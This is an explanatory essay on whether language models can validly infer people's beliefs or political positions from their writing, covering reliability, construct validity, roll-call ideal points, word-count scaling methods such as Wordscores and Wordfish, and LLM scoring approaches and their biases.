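# Can language models validly measure people's beliefs from their writing?

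## What it means to measure a belief from writing

Stance inference means having a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, read what someone has written and report that person's position on a question. For example, a researcher might give the model ten social media posts by one person, ask how worried that person is about AI, and get back "8 out of 10". Researchers, companies and hobbyists all collect numbers like this because the posts already exist, whereas a survey takes people's time and needs their cooperation.

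The 8 looks like a reading from an instrument. We need to know what the instrument measures before we can judge how well it works.

### Three things the number could describe

The score of 8 might describe the position of the text, which is how much alarm about AI these ten posts contain, regardless of who wrote them or why. It might describe the expressed stance, which is the position the author takes in the posts, whether or not they hold it privately. Or it might describe the latent belief, which is what the author actually believes is true or right. Nobody can observe a latent belief directly, so we have to infer it from what the person says or does.

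What a text says, the stance its writer expresses, and what the writer believes can all differ. A person who copies out apocalyptic predictions to laugh at them has produced an alarming text without expressing alarm. A press officer who writes up the company's grave concern about AI has expressed a stance but may not share it. People can also hold beliefs they never express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are morally wrong and wants to keep that opinion private.

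Even identifying a writer's stance from a text is harder than it looks. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), a paper about Portugal's AMALIA model, describes a text that mentions a president while expressing moral outrage about something else. The text uses the vocabulary of authority and subversion (order, duty, rebellion), but those words aren't enough to tell whether the writer takes any stance towards hierarchy.

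Published work sometimes fails to distinguish the targets. In *Modeling Latent Dimensions of Human Beliefs*, Vu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) call their system a "Latent Beliefs Model". It finds dimensions in a language model's numerical representations of text and generates a phrase for each, such as "the world is truly in your favor". They tested it with an intrusion task, in which judges try to spot the item that doesn't belong, and by sorting tweets into categories of belief. Those are reasonable tests of whether the system organises text sensibly, but neither compares its output with what the people tweeting believe.

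Worry isn't quite the same as belief, which *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance can lose more sleep over it than someone who thinks it has a 50% chance. The prompt "how worried is the author?" doesn't specify what to score, so an 8 could reflect the probability the author assigns, how much sleep they lose, or just how often they bring up the subject.

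### From belief to score

If the target is the latent belief, the score measures it only indirectly. The belief contributes to a decision to write, the decision leads to a text, and the model turns the text into a score. Factors other than the belief influence every step.

People choose to write about what is in the news, what their followers reward and what annoyed them that morning. Many people who worry about AI never post about it, and a scoring rule that gives 0 to anyone who never mentions AI counts them as unconcerned. Someone also chose these ten posts, perhaps from thousands.

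Once someone decides to write, the audience, the platform's conventions, irony, exaggeration, what their employer would tolerate, and their other beliefs all affect the text. A furious post about AI and jobs may reflect the author's view of large corporations more than their view of AI. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) shows this in a causal diagram in which several attitudes influence one text and the model's scores depend on that text.

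In the last link, from text to score, the result depends on the wording of the prompt, the labels on the scale, the model's assumptions about what sort of person writes like this, and some randomness from run to run. Researchers have the most control over this link, though no prompt can correct distortions introduced before the text was written. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* recommends splitting a concept into small checks that a model can answer from visible features of the text. Some checks detect whether the topic is at issue, and others distinguish the concept from its neighbours. For worry about AI, a detection check might be whether the post concerns AI's dangers, and a distinction check might be whether the author is voicing concern or reporting someone else's. These checks should help, but the paper cautions that success on them doesn't establish that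 the scores predict anything or carry over to other populations.

### Reliability

Psychologists have worked on a version of this problem since the early twentieth century, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them. A latent variable is an attribute that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden) uses as its first example the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without extraordinary intelligence. Intelligence is the latent variable in this example, because only the equation can be observed.

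The idea has a precise statistical form, which psychometricians call local independence. If a latent variable θ accounts for two observations x₁ and x₂, then among people with the same θ the observations are unrelated:

P(x₁, x₂ | θ) = P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ)

For the ten posts, the test requires that, among people equally worried about AI, the alarm in one post carries no information about the alarm in the next. This is demanding, because someone with a dramatic prose style writes dramatically every time, at any level of worry. But passing the test wouldn't prove much, since, as Borsboom and colleagues point out, the results of people tossing coins can fit a standard latent variable model perfectly.

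Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. The classical model writes each observed score as a true score plus an error:

X = T + E

*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* illustrates it with students who hide their ages by flipping a coin, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. No single answer is right, but each student's average over many flips closes in on the real age. T is that long-run average. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of X is the variance of T plus the variance of E, and reliability is the share that belongs to T:

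reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

"True score" is a misleading name, because the average of many repeats includes any error that occurs in all of them. If a model takes one author's sarcasm at face value and adds two points every time, those two points are part of T and do not lower the reliability.

Reliability also depends on what is repeated. Rerunning the same prompt on the same ten posts tests only the model's randomness, so a reliability of 0.99 from reruns doesn't show how consistent the scores are across different posts by the same person, which is much closer to what a user cares about. Averaging several posts helps. If scores for single posts correlate at only 0.3 with one another across authors, and the posts are interchangeable, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of ten posts a reliability of (10 × 0.3) / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81.

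### Validity

Construct validity is how far a score reflects the thing it is named after. A committee of American psychologists introduced the term in the early 1950s. The classic account, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that shows up in test performance. Construct validity is at issue whenever no available measure fully defines the attribute, as with private beliefs.

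In their best example, a psychologist measures "compulsive rigidity" by counting dots in a patient's drawing and checks the count against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist rated one easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so the ratings may be no better than the test they were used to check. The same problem arises when a model's measure of belief is checked against human coders who read the ten posts or, in a different way, against a survey.

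There is no perfect measure of belief to check a score against, so the evidence that the score is valid has to come from many imperfect comparisons. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes towards the church whose designers showed that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. Finding no difference would have been strong evidence against the scale, but a perfect split would also have been suspicious, since some people go to church without much enthusiasm.

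Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned this into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Convergent validity is agreement between a score and another measure of the same thing. Discriminant validity requires the score to agree more with measures of its target than with measures of other things. To check both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations. For example, a researcher could have the model score posts for worry about AI and for general gloominess, then survey the people who wrote them about both. If the model's "worry" score correlates as strongly with surveyed gloominess as with surveyed worry, the score is mislabeled.

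Their survey of existing data was discouraging. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The scores depended far more on the method of measurement than on the trait. One common form of this problem is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone colours every specific judgement. There is no obvious reason why a language model that rates five attitudes from one post should be immune.

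Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity on a single continuum, from agreement between maximally similar methods (reliability) to agreement between maximally different ones (validity). Comparing two runs of the same prompt is at the extreme reliability end. Comparing models from different companies is slightly closer to validity, though how much closer is unclear if both models learned from much the same text. Comparing a model's answer with the author's own is considerably closer.

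### The ceiling on agreement

Random error puts a limit on how well two measures can agree, even if both target exactly the same thing. In the version given by Trafimow (2016), in *The attenuation of correlation coefficients*, the correlation a researcher should expect to observe is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The observed correlation between two measures can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the true correlation can't exceed 1. Suppose a model's scores have a reliability of 0.99 and a survey has a reliability of 0.80 because people answer differently when asked again. The ceiling is √(0.99 × 0.80) = 0.89. Even if the model measured exactly what the survey is meant to measure, without bias, the two would correlate at only 0.89.

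A correlation of 0.70 against that survey implies an estimated true correlation of about 0.79, after dividing by 0.89 to correct for noise. The same correction raises a correlation of 0.15 only to 0.17, so noise can't explain the weak result. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina found roughly this problem in submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation, where reruns agreed almost perfectly but the scores barely tracked the submitters' own survey answers. High reliability raises the maximum correlation a measure can reach, but it doesn't guarantee any correlation.

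Improving the survey's reliability would raise the ceiling more than improving the model's. Raising the model's reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.89. Then raising the survey's from 0.80 to 0.95 would lift it to 0.97.

The ceiling holds only if the random errors in the two measures are unrelated. If two models misinterpret the same ambiguous joke, they share an error, and their agreement can rise above the ceiling without either measuring the author's belief more accurately.

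### What sort of thing is a belief?

So far, "the latent belief" has meant something definite that a score can measure accurately or inaccurately. Whether such a thing exists is still disputed, and the meaning of "valid" depends on the answer.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. On this realist view, a writer has some real level of worry, other people have other levels, and those differences cause differences in the scores their writing receives.

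The main argument for realism starts from the fact that tests can be wrong. If a test places John above Jane, everyone who uses such tests accepts that the ranking could be mistaken, and they can even calculate the probability of a mistake. For that to be possible, as Borsboom and colleagues put it in their earlier paper, "there must be something to be wrong about." They contrast attributes such as dominance, which lead people to answer questions in a certain way, with socioeconomic status, which merely summarises income, education and neighbourhood and does not cause them. A realist about worry thinks that worry, like dominance, leads people to answer as they do.

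The same paper adds a large qualification: the evidence usually comes from comparing people with one another, so it supports a causal claim about differences between people but doesn't show that the same variable operates inside any one of them. A model that ranks a thousand writers correctly may still mislead about one writer who scored 6 in January and 8 in March. Interpreting that increase as a change of mind requires separate evidence from following individuals over time.

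Realism about the attribute fits well with representationalism, which Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls probably the dominant view among philosophers. On this view, to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, available for reasoning. That representation helps cause what the person says.

Schwitzgebel himself defends the rival view, dispositionalism, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000). Believing that there is beer in the fridge, his stock example, is nothing more than fitting a certain profile of dispositions well enough. Someone who fits it tends to say there is beer, go to the fridge when thirsty, feel surprised at finding none, and infer that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Believing is like being hot-tempered, and people can fit the profile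 partly. Schwitzgebel also excuses some departures from the profile. If Joe denies having beer because he is too stingy to share it, his denial doesn't count against his believing it is there.

The difficult cases for stance inference are sincere writers whose behavior doesn't match what they write. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes someone who honestly says that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as if they weren't. Schwitzgebel concludes that it is not quite right to say either that this person has the belief or that they lack it. A similar case might be an author who posts sincere warnings about AI every week but hands every important decision to a chatbot without unease.

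Moore and Botterill (2023) reject this account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, and representationalists object that it lists patterns of behaviour without explaining what produces them. Schwitzgebel replies that nobody has to find an internal switch for extraversion before calling someone an extravert. The two views partly overlap, because a dispositionalist can agree that something real in the author's head produced the posts while denying that it has to be one thing with one value.

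Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003), in *Validity and Truth*, argue that what "valid" means depends on the theory of measurement behind it. The score of 8 out of 10 illustrates this. For a realist, the score is valid if differences in worry cause differences in score, and each author has a correct score. If the model and a good survey disagree, at least one of them is wrong. For a dispositionalist, the score is valid to the extent that it represents the author's whole profile, including what they would say in private, feel on reading the news, and do. Public posts show only part of that profile. The score is a fair summary if that part matches the rest; otherwise no single number is right, and two sound methods can disagree without either being at fault. This distinction probably doesn't matter when comparing the average worry of two large groups, but it does when making a claim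 about one named person.

### Evidence that bears on the question

Different kinds of evidence test different links in the chain from belief to text to score. Scoring the same text repeatedly exposes random error in the model. Comparisons with expert coders test whether the model scores a text as informed people would, and comparisons with votes check its scores against behaviour outside the text. Writers' own survey answers are closer to the belief itself, but they add the errors of self-report. Research on self-censorship, and on what people say in public and in private, addresses the earlier links, between what people believe and what they write. Experimenters can also change a cue such as the writer's name or party, keep the text the same, and see whether the score changes.

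## Ideal points and text scaling before language models

Long before language models, political scientists placed people on a left-right line using only records of what those people did. They began with votes, which are much easier to compare than prose because every legislator votes yes or no on the same bill and the vote is recorded. An ideal point is the place on the line that best accounts for a person's votes. Later methods applied the same idea to texts by counting words.

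Researchers still check newer scores against these older ones, so it matters what the older ones measure. The older methods are also easy to inspect, because when one puts a senator in the wrong place, researchers can usually trace the error to specific words or votes.

### Ideal points from votes

*A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1985) introduced the best-known method, NOMINATE (short for "nominal three-step estimation"). NOMINATE treats each legislator as a fixed point in a space, usually a line. Each vote is a choice between two other points, one for the policy that follows if the bill passes and one for the policy that follows if it fails. Legislators tend to vote for the nearer point, with some random error.

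Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, derive a close relative of NOMINATE that is easier to follow. Suppose legislator i has ideal point x_i. On bill j, a yes leads to a policy at ζ_j and a no leads to a policy at ψ_j. The legislator dislikes each outcome in proportion to its squared distance, give or take some noise, and so votes yes when

(x_i − ψ_j)² − (x_i − ζ_j)² > noise

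The x_i² terms cancel, which leaves 2(ζ_j − ψ_j)x_i + ψ_j² − ζ_j² on the left. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_j, dividing through by σ_j gives

P(yes) = Φ(β_j x_i − α_j)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. The term β_j equals 2(ζ_j − ψ_j)/σ_j. Its size reflects how sharply the bill divides the two ends of the line, and its sign shows which end favours the bill. The term α_j equals (ζ_j² − ψ_j²)/σ_j. The tipping point, α_j/β_j, lies halfway between the two outcomes. If β_j is 2 and α_j is 1, the tipping point is 0.5, so a legislator at 1 votes yes with probability 0.84 and one at 0 with probability 0.16.

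Educational testers use the same equation for exams, with a student's ability in place of x_i and the difficulty of a question in place of α_j.

We observe only the votes. If we knew the bills' numbers, we could estimate the legislators' by regression, and vice versa, so the algorithm starts from an arbitrary guess and alternates between the two. The zero, the unit and the direction of the line are arbitrary, so the researcher has to fix them, for example by putting Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. Researchers also choose the label "left to right" themselves, after seeing who is at each end.

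A single dimension accounts for most votes in the US Congress. Clinton and colleagues fitted the model to 444,326 individual votes in the House of 1999–2001 and classified 89.9% of them correctly. That figure slightly overstates the model's success, because many votes are lopsided and guessing that everyone sides with the majority would also do well on those. Stronger evidence is that 1,007 of the 1,073 roll calls split members along the estimated dimension, and only two of the exceptions were closer than 60–40. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed every roll call from 1789 to 1985 and found one dominant dimension, with a weaker second one in some periods.

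Clinton and colleagues' ideal points correlated at 0.996 with those from a later version of NOMINATE. Both methods applied similar models to largely the same votes, so this agreement falls near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

### From votes to beliefs

The line may not represent what legislators believe. The model assumes that, once we know the ideal points, knowing how one legislator voted doesn't help predict how another voted. Party leaders violate this assumption whenever they pressure their members. Clinton and colleagues point out that the estimated ideal points then reflect this pressure, which makes the parties look further apart than their members' preferences are.

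A change of job can have a similar effect. In 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate and made Tom Daschle majority leader. When Clinton and colleagues estimated ideal points before and after the switch, Daschle went from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. His convictions are unlikely to have shifted that far just as his job changed.

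Votes also don't show the reasons behind them. Vafa, Naidu and Blei (2020), in *Text-Based Ideal Points*, looked into why Bernie Sanders ranks as only the 17th most liberal senator by votes. One influential vote was on a bill to roll back parts of the Patriot Act, the US surveillance law. Sanders voted no because the bill didn't cut surveillance enough. One Democrat and 30 Republicans also voted no, but almost all of them didn't want to cut it at all. The model uses only the "no", not the reason for it, so this vote moves its estimate of Sanders to the right.

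### Consistency and extremity

The political scientist David Broockman raised a more basic objection in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2016), arguing that an ideal point measures how consistently someone takes one side across issues, not how extreme they are on any one of them. One voter might want the government to run all of health care and also want to ban every abortion, while another wants small compromises on both. Both voters can end up in the middle of the scale, although only the first has extreme views.

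The equation shows why. Suppose a survey has ten questions, all with β_j = 1 and α_j = 0, where yes is the conservative answer. For someone who gives five conservative answers and five liberal ones, the likelihood is

Φ(x)⁵ × (1 − Φ(x))⁵

which is highest at x = 0. It makes no difference whether the five-five split comes from strong views that point in opposite directions or from tossing a coin.

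Defenders of ideal points can reply that better questions would tell these people apart. A real centrist should accept mild proposals from both sides and reject radical ones from both. If the proposals vary enough, the model will fit the centrist's answers but not those of someone with mixed extreme views. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to American surveys and concluded that many people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers do hold centrist views.

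The objection is also weaker for legislators. If positions on one line predict about 90% of votes in the House, few members can have strongly mixed records. But some of that consistency may come from party discipline. Votes also don't reveal how far apart a bill's two outcomes were. A bill that would change little, on which people vote predictably, can have the same α_j and β_j as a bill that would change a lot, on which they vote erratically.

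Broockman's objection is harder to dismiss when applied to the public. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates that a single dimension accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in Americans' opinions on prominent issues. Stable views particular to each person account for about three sevenths, and unstable answers account for the rest. So ideal points seem to summarize the positions of members of Congress fairly well but to predict an ordinary person's opinion on any one question poorly.

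The same problem would affect a general "pro-AI or anti-AI" score. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but opposes nearly all regulation of it might score 5 out of 10, and so might someone who has barely thought about either. Scoring each question separately avoids this.

### Wordscores

Most people never vote on a bill, but many write. In *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) proposed Wordscores, a way to score texts without reading them. The researcher picks a few reference texts whose positions are already known, perhaps from a survey of experts. The program then uses the words in those texts to estimate the positions of new ones.

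In their example, the word "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in reference text A, which has a position of −1, and 30 times per 10,000 words in reference text B, which has a position of +1. If you come across the word "choice" and know only that it comes from one of these texts, the probability is 10/40 = 0.25 that you are reading A and 0.75 that you are reading B. The score of the word is the position you should expect:

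0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × (+1) = +0.5

A new text's score is the average score of its words, weighted by how often each word occurs and leaving out words that don't appear in the reference texts. Words like "the" are about equally common in every text, so they score near the middle and pull every text's score towards it. Researchers usually rescale the scores to spread them back out, though they disagree about how.

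The positions assigned to the reference texts determine what the scale measures. If the researcher replaces their economic policy positions with their social policy positions, the same word counts produce a social policy scale. The method only works if words indicate the same positions in the new texts as in the reference texts. Laver and colleagues warn against using party manifestos as reference texts for speeches, because politicians use different words in writing and in speech.

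Laver and colleagues' best test was the British election of 1997. Experts had placed Labour to the left of the Liberal Democrats on economic policy in 1992, but by 1997 the two had swapped places. Laver and colleagues scored words using the 1992 manifestos, then used those word scores to place the 1997 manifestos. On the experts' 20-point scale, the Liberal Democrats came out at 5.0, Labour at 9.2 and the Conservatives at 17.2. A separate expert survey in 1997 put them at 5.8, 10.3 and 15.1. The test covered only three parties, but a method that had learned only each party's house style would have kept Labour to the left of the Liberal Democrats.

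The results for Ireland were less clear. Wordscores placed Fianna Fáil's 1997 manifesto to the right of Fine Gael's, whereas experts put the two parties almost level. Laver and colleagues speculate that the experts were reading between the lines, because parties preparing for a coalition may not be entirely sincere about policy. If so, Wordscores measured the text's position, while the experts judged something closer to what the party really wanted. But Laver and colleagues concede that their estimates may have been worse in Ireland, where the reference manifestos were short. One small party's score had a 95% confidence interval from 0.0 to 7.6.

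One worry is that "no choice" counts as a use of "choice". Laver and colleagues reply that people rarely argue that way. In Britain in the 1990s, opponents of more choice in schools and health care talked about planning and coordination rather than demanding "less choice". Each word only has to indicate the right position more often than not, because a manifesto contains thousands of words.

That defence is reasonable for manifestos, but it depends on opponents avoiding each other's vocabulary. On social media, people constantly quote their opponents, often to mock them. Someone who writes ten posts making fun of the phrase "AI apocalypse" probably uses it more than most people who fear an AI apocalypse.

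### Wordfish

Wordscores needs reference texts, and good ones may not exist. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, removed that requirement with Wordfish, which they demonstrated on German parties from 1990 to 2005. It needs only a table of how often each word occurs in each text. If λ_ij is the number of times we should expect text i to use word j, then

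log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j ω_i

(The α and β here are different from those in the voting equation.) α_i accounts for longer texts using more of every word, and ψ_j accounts for some words being common everywhere. ω_i is the text's position, and β_j is how strongly the word's use depends on that position. Suppose β_j is 0.7 for "deficit". Since e^0.7 is about 2, a text at +1 should use the word about twice as often as a text of the same length at 0, and about four times as often as one at −1. For "the", β_j should be close to zero.

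In *austin*, a manual for software that runs both methods, Lowe admits to "some heroic assumptions about language generation". One is that a single dimension is enough, and another is that word counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. A third is local independence again, the assumption that words are independent once we know the text's position. This is plainly false, since a writer who has just typed "climate" is quite likely to type "change". The program therefore treats connected words as separate evidence and will tend to understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

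The bigger difficulty is that nothing outside the texts determines what the dimension means. The algorithm finds whichever dimension best accounts for differences in word use. That might be left versus right, or the topic or style of the texts, and the researcher has to work out which.

### Mistaking topic for position

Lauderdale and Herzog (2016), in *Measuring political positions from legislative speech*, ran Wordfish on a US Senate debate from 23 December 2009, just before a key vote on Barack Obama's health care bill. Wordfish placed most Democrats and Republicans at opposite ends of the scale, but it put Kent Conrad and Max Baucus, two Democrats who supported the bill, at the far right of the scale.

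Conrad's speech looked Republican because he had changed the subject. He had begun by announcing a speech about the national debt limit instead of health care, and Republicans were using "debt" and "deficit" to attack the bill. Baucus was managing the debate for the Democrats, and his score reflects how he argued. He kept answering Republican objections about the deficit and the Constitution, which meant using the same words.

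Lauderdale and Herzog's solution, Wordshoal, runs Wordfish separately on each debate, then fits the one line that best accounts for where legislators stood across all the debates. An error like Conrad's should average out, but someone who regularly engages with opponents, as Baucus did here, could still be misplaced.

In the Irish parliament of 2002–07, Wordfish scores correlated at 0.15 with whether a politician belonged to the governing coalition, while Wordshoal scores correlated at 0.89. This is a big improvement, but Lauderdale and Herzog conclude that the main dimension in Irish speeches is government versus opposition, so an election could change a politician's score even if their beliefs stayed the same.

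Wordshoal needs a label for each debate, which rules out tweets. The text-based ideal points of Vafa and colleagues need only the texts and their authors' names. Their model discovers topics from words that tend to occur together and estimates how each topic's vocabulary changes with the author's position. The expected count of word v in document d, by an author with ideal point x, is a sum over topics k:

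Σ_k θ_dk × β_kv × exp(x × η_kv)

Here θ_dk is how much the document discusses the topic, β_kv is how common the word is when a centrist discusses it, and η_kv is how strongly the word is associated with one political side. On immigration, for instance, senators on the left talk about "Dreamers" and those on the right about "laws" and "homeland security".

This method can also be used for people who have no voting record in common. It used tweets alone to place the 2020 Democratic presidential candidates on a line, with Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders at one end and Steve Bullock and John Delaney at the other. The order is plausible, but it can't be checked against shared votes.

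### Agreement with votes and experts

For senators there are votes to check against. Vafa and colleagues compared all three methods with vote-based ideal points and found these correlations:

| Method | Speeches, 2009–11 | Speeches, 2011–13 | Speeches, 2013–15 | Tweets, 2015–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordfish | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Wordshoal | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 | not applicable |
| Text-based ideal points | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

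The high correlations are less impressive than they look, because the Senate consists of two parties that barely overlap. Suppose two scores both put the average Democrat at −1 and the average Republican at +1, with equal numbers of each and a standard deviation of 0.4 within each party. Even if the two scores were uncorrelated within each party, they would correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.4²), or 0.86, across the whole Senate. A method that detected only party could therefore do about this well.

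To measure individual positions, a score has to distinguish people in the same party. Lauderdale and Herzog checked this for Wordshoal and found moderate correlations within parties between senators' speech positions and their votes. So the speeches contain some information about individuals, though less than the correlations for the whole Senate suggest.

In *Computers, coders, and voters*, Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues (2015) ran a larger test on 254 manifestos from 33 elections in Denmark and Germany. They compared each method's ranking of the parties with the experts' ranking. The average rank correlation for Wordscores was 0.8 in both countries. For Wordfish it was 0.7 in Germany but only 0.2 in Denmark, even though the researchers had chosen whichever direction of the Wordfish scale agreed best with the benchmarks. These averages are fairly crude, since a typical German election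 had only four or five manifestos to rank.

The main reason for the gap seems to be manifesto length. German manifestos averaged about 10,300 words and Danish ones about 1,200. When Hjorth and colleagues randomly cut the German manifestos down to Danish length, roughly half of Wordfish's advantage in Germany disappeared. They attribute the other half to more ideologically charged language. Length would also be a problem for using Wordfish on social media, because ten posts might contain only a few hundred words, many of them unrelated to politics.

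### Sensitivity to preparation and blindness to negation

Before counting words, a researcher has to decide whether to remove punctuation and common words such as "the". Neither decision should change anyone's estimated political position. But *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Matthew Denny and Arthur Spirling showing that Wordfish is highly sensitive to choices like these. Rerunning the program on the same prepared texts wouldn't reveal this sensitivity.

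Counting words also discards the difference between supporting something and attacking it. Jeff Sessions voted as a conservative, but Vafa and colleagues' text-based ideal points placed him as a moderate. One of the speeches that contributed most to that estimate attacked DACA, the Obama policy that let undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children work legally. According to the fitted model, the most liberal senator would have used the term "DACA" about once in such a speech, and the most conservative about 0.04 times. Criticising the policy by name therefore counted as evidence of liberalism. Laver and colleagues had hoped that such cases would be rare.

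Deb Fischer, a Republican, was the 11th most extreme senator by votes but the 43rd by tweets, largely because of her tweets about equal pay for women. In one, she pointed out that a 1963 law already lets women sue for wage discrimination. That could easily be an argument against a new law, but it contains the words that liberals use.

Nanni and colleagues describe two weaknesses here. Word counts don't capture the similarity between different wordings of the same position, such as "homophobic outbursts" and "anti-gay propaganda". People can also use nearly the same words to express opposite positions, such as "Migrants are responsible for the increased crime rates" and the claim that migrants are responsible for fewer crimes than locals.

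Their own method, SemScale, addresses the first weakness. It represents each word as a list of numbers, chosen so that words with similar meanings have similar lists, and compares texts using those numbers instead of exact words. In speeches from the European Parliament, it often recovered parties' positions on European integration better than Wordfish did. But it still represents a text by combining the meanings of individual words, so it helps little with the two sentences about migrants.

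## How a language model turns writing into a score

Language models rarely confuse sentences like the two about migrants. Given a prompt, a language model predicts the text that follows by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number), and the program running the model picks one. If the prompt contains a post and a request for a score, the next token is usually a number.

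### Asking and averaging

The simplest procedure is pointwise scoring, in which the model scores one text at a time. *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2024) applies it to tweets by US senators. Each prompt contained one tweet and the question "Where does this text stand on the 'left' to 'right' wing scale?" The model had to answer with a number from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the tweet had no political content. Le Mens and Gallego set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the model would choose its most probable token. A senator's position was the average score of 100 of their tweets, chosen at random. For party manifestos, Le Mens and Gallego averaged the scores of the sentences.

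The averages tracked senators' votes closely. Scoring 900 tweets with GPT-4 cost about $1.50, whereas paying people to rate them cost £1,626.

The average leaves out texts that get an NA. Suppose seven of someone's ten posts get an NA because they aren't about AI, and the model scores the other three at 80, 90 and 40 for worry about AI. Leaving out the seven gives an average of 70. Counting them as 0 gives 21, and counting them as a neutral 50 gives 56. The 70 measures how worried the author sounds when discussing AI, while the 21 also depends on how often they discuss it.

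Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, measured position and salience separately when they scored 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. For each sentence, the model gave one score for the sentence's position on the issue and another for its salience, meaning how much the sentence was about that issue. They averaged position over only the relevant sentences and salience over all sentences. The separation matters because a party can write about climate policy at length in order to reject it.

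Models disagree about which sentences are relevant. GPT-4o judged about 4% of the same 23,932 sentences to be on topic, compared with 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the models exclude most sentences, some averages are based on very little text. In the manifesto of Die PARTEI, a German satirical party, each model found only one or two relevant sentences out of 43.

Smaller models can make the opposite mistake. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. The smaller ones seemed unable to answer NA, and some gave a left-right score to remarks like "I agree".

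Averaging also gives every sentence the same weight, so a pledge to nationalise the banks counts no more than a pledge to review bus fares.

### Summarising first

In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) have the model read a whole manifesto in its original language and write an English summary of 300–400 words on a single issue, such as immigration. In a second prompt, they describe what each number from 1 to 7 means and have the model score the summary on that scale, or answer NA if the party's position is unclear.

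They applied this to 235 manifestos in 21 languages, on six issues. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a summary, and each scored all three summaries, producing nine scores per issue. A second run, with three scored examples in the prompt, produced nine more. The final position is the average of all 18 scores, excluding NAs.

When Benoit and colleagues skipped the summaries, the results were substantially worse and the models returned far more NAs, probably because they failed to find the relevant passages in a long document. Le Mens and Gallego also got worse results when they put a whole manifesto into one prompt, but putting a senator's tweets into one prompt worked about as well as scoring them separately. It may therefore not matter much whether ten short posts are scored together or separately.

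Summaries also let a researcher read what a score is based on, but the model may add things that aren't in the original text. If a manifesto didn't mention an issue, GPT-4o tended to note this in its summary and then infer a position from the party's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini were more likely to note only that the issue was absent. On immigration, 42% of the scores based on Claude's summaries were missing, compared with 24% for GPT-4o's.

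The inferred positions may often be right, but they describe what similar parties usually think. Inferring positions this way would be more worrying with individuals, since someone who posts only about taxes and gun rights could get a score for their views on AI.

### Bunching

When models rate text on a numeric scale, they use some numbers far more than others. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked several models to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B answered 1 or 8 for most of them.

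A finer scale helps less than you might expect. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), three models could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but each used only 33 to 37 of them. They used some of those rarely, so the variety was equivalent to about 9 to 12 equally common scores. One model, DeepSeek, gave 85, 75, 45 or 65 in 70% of its answers.

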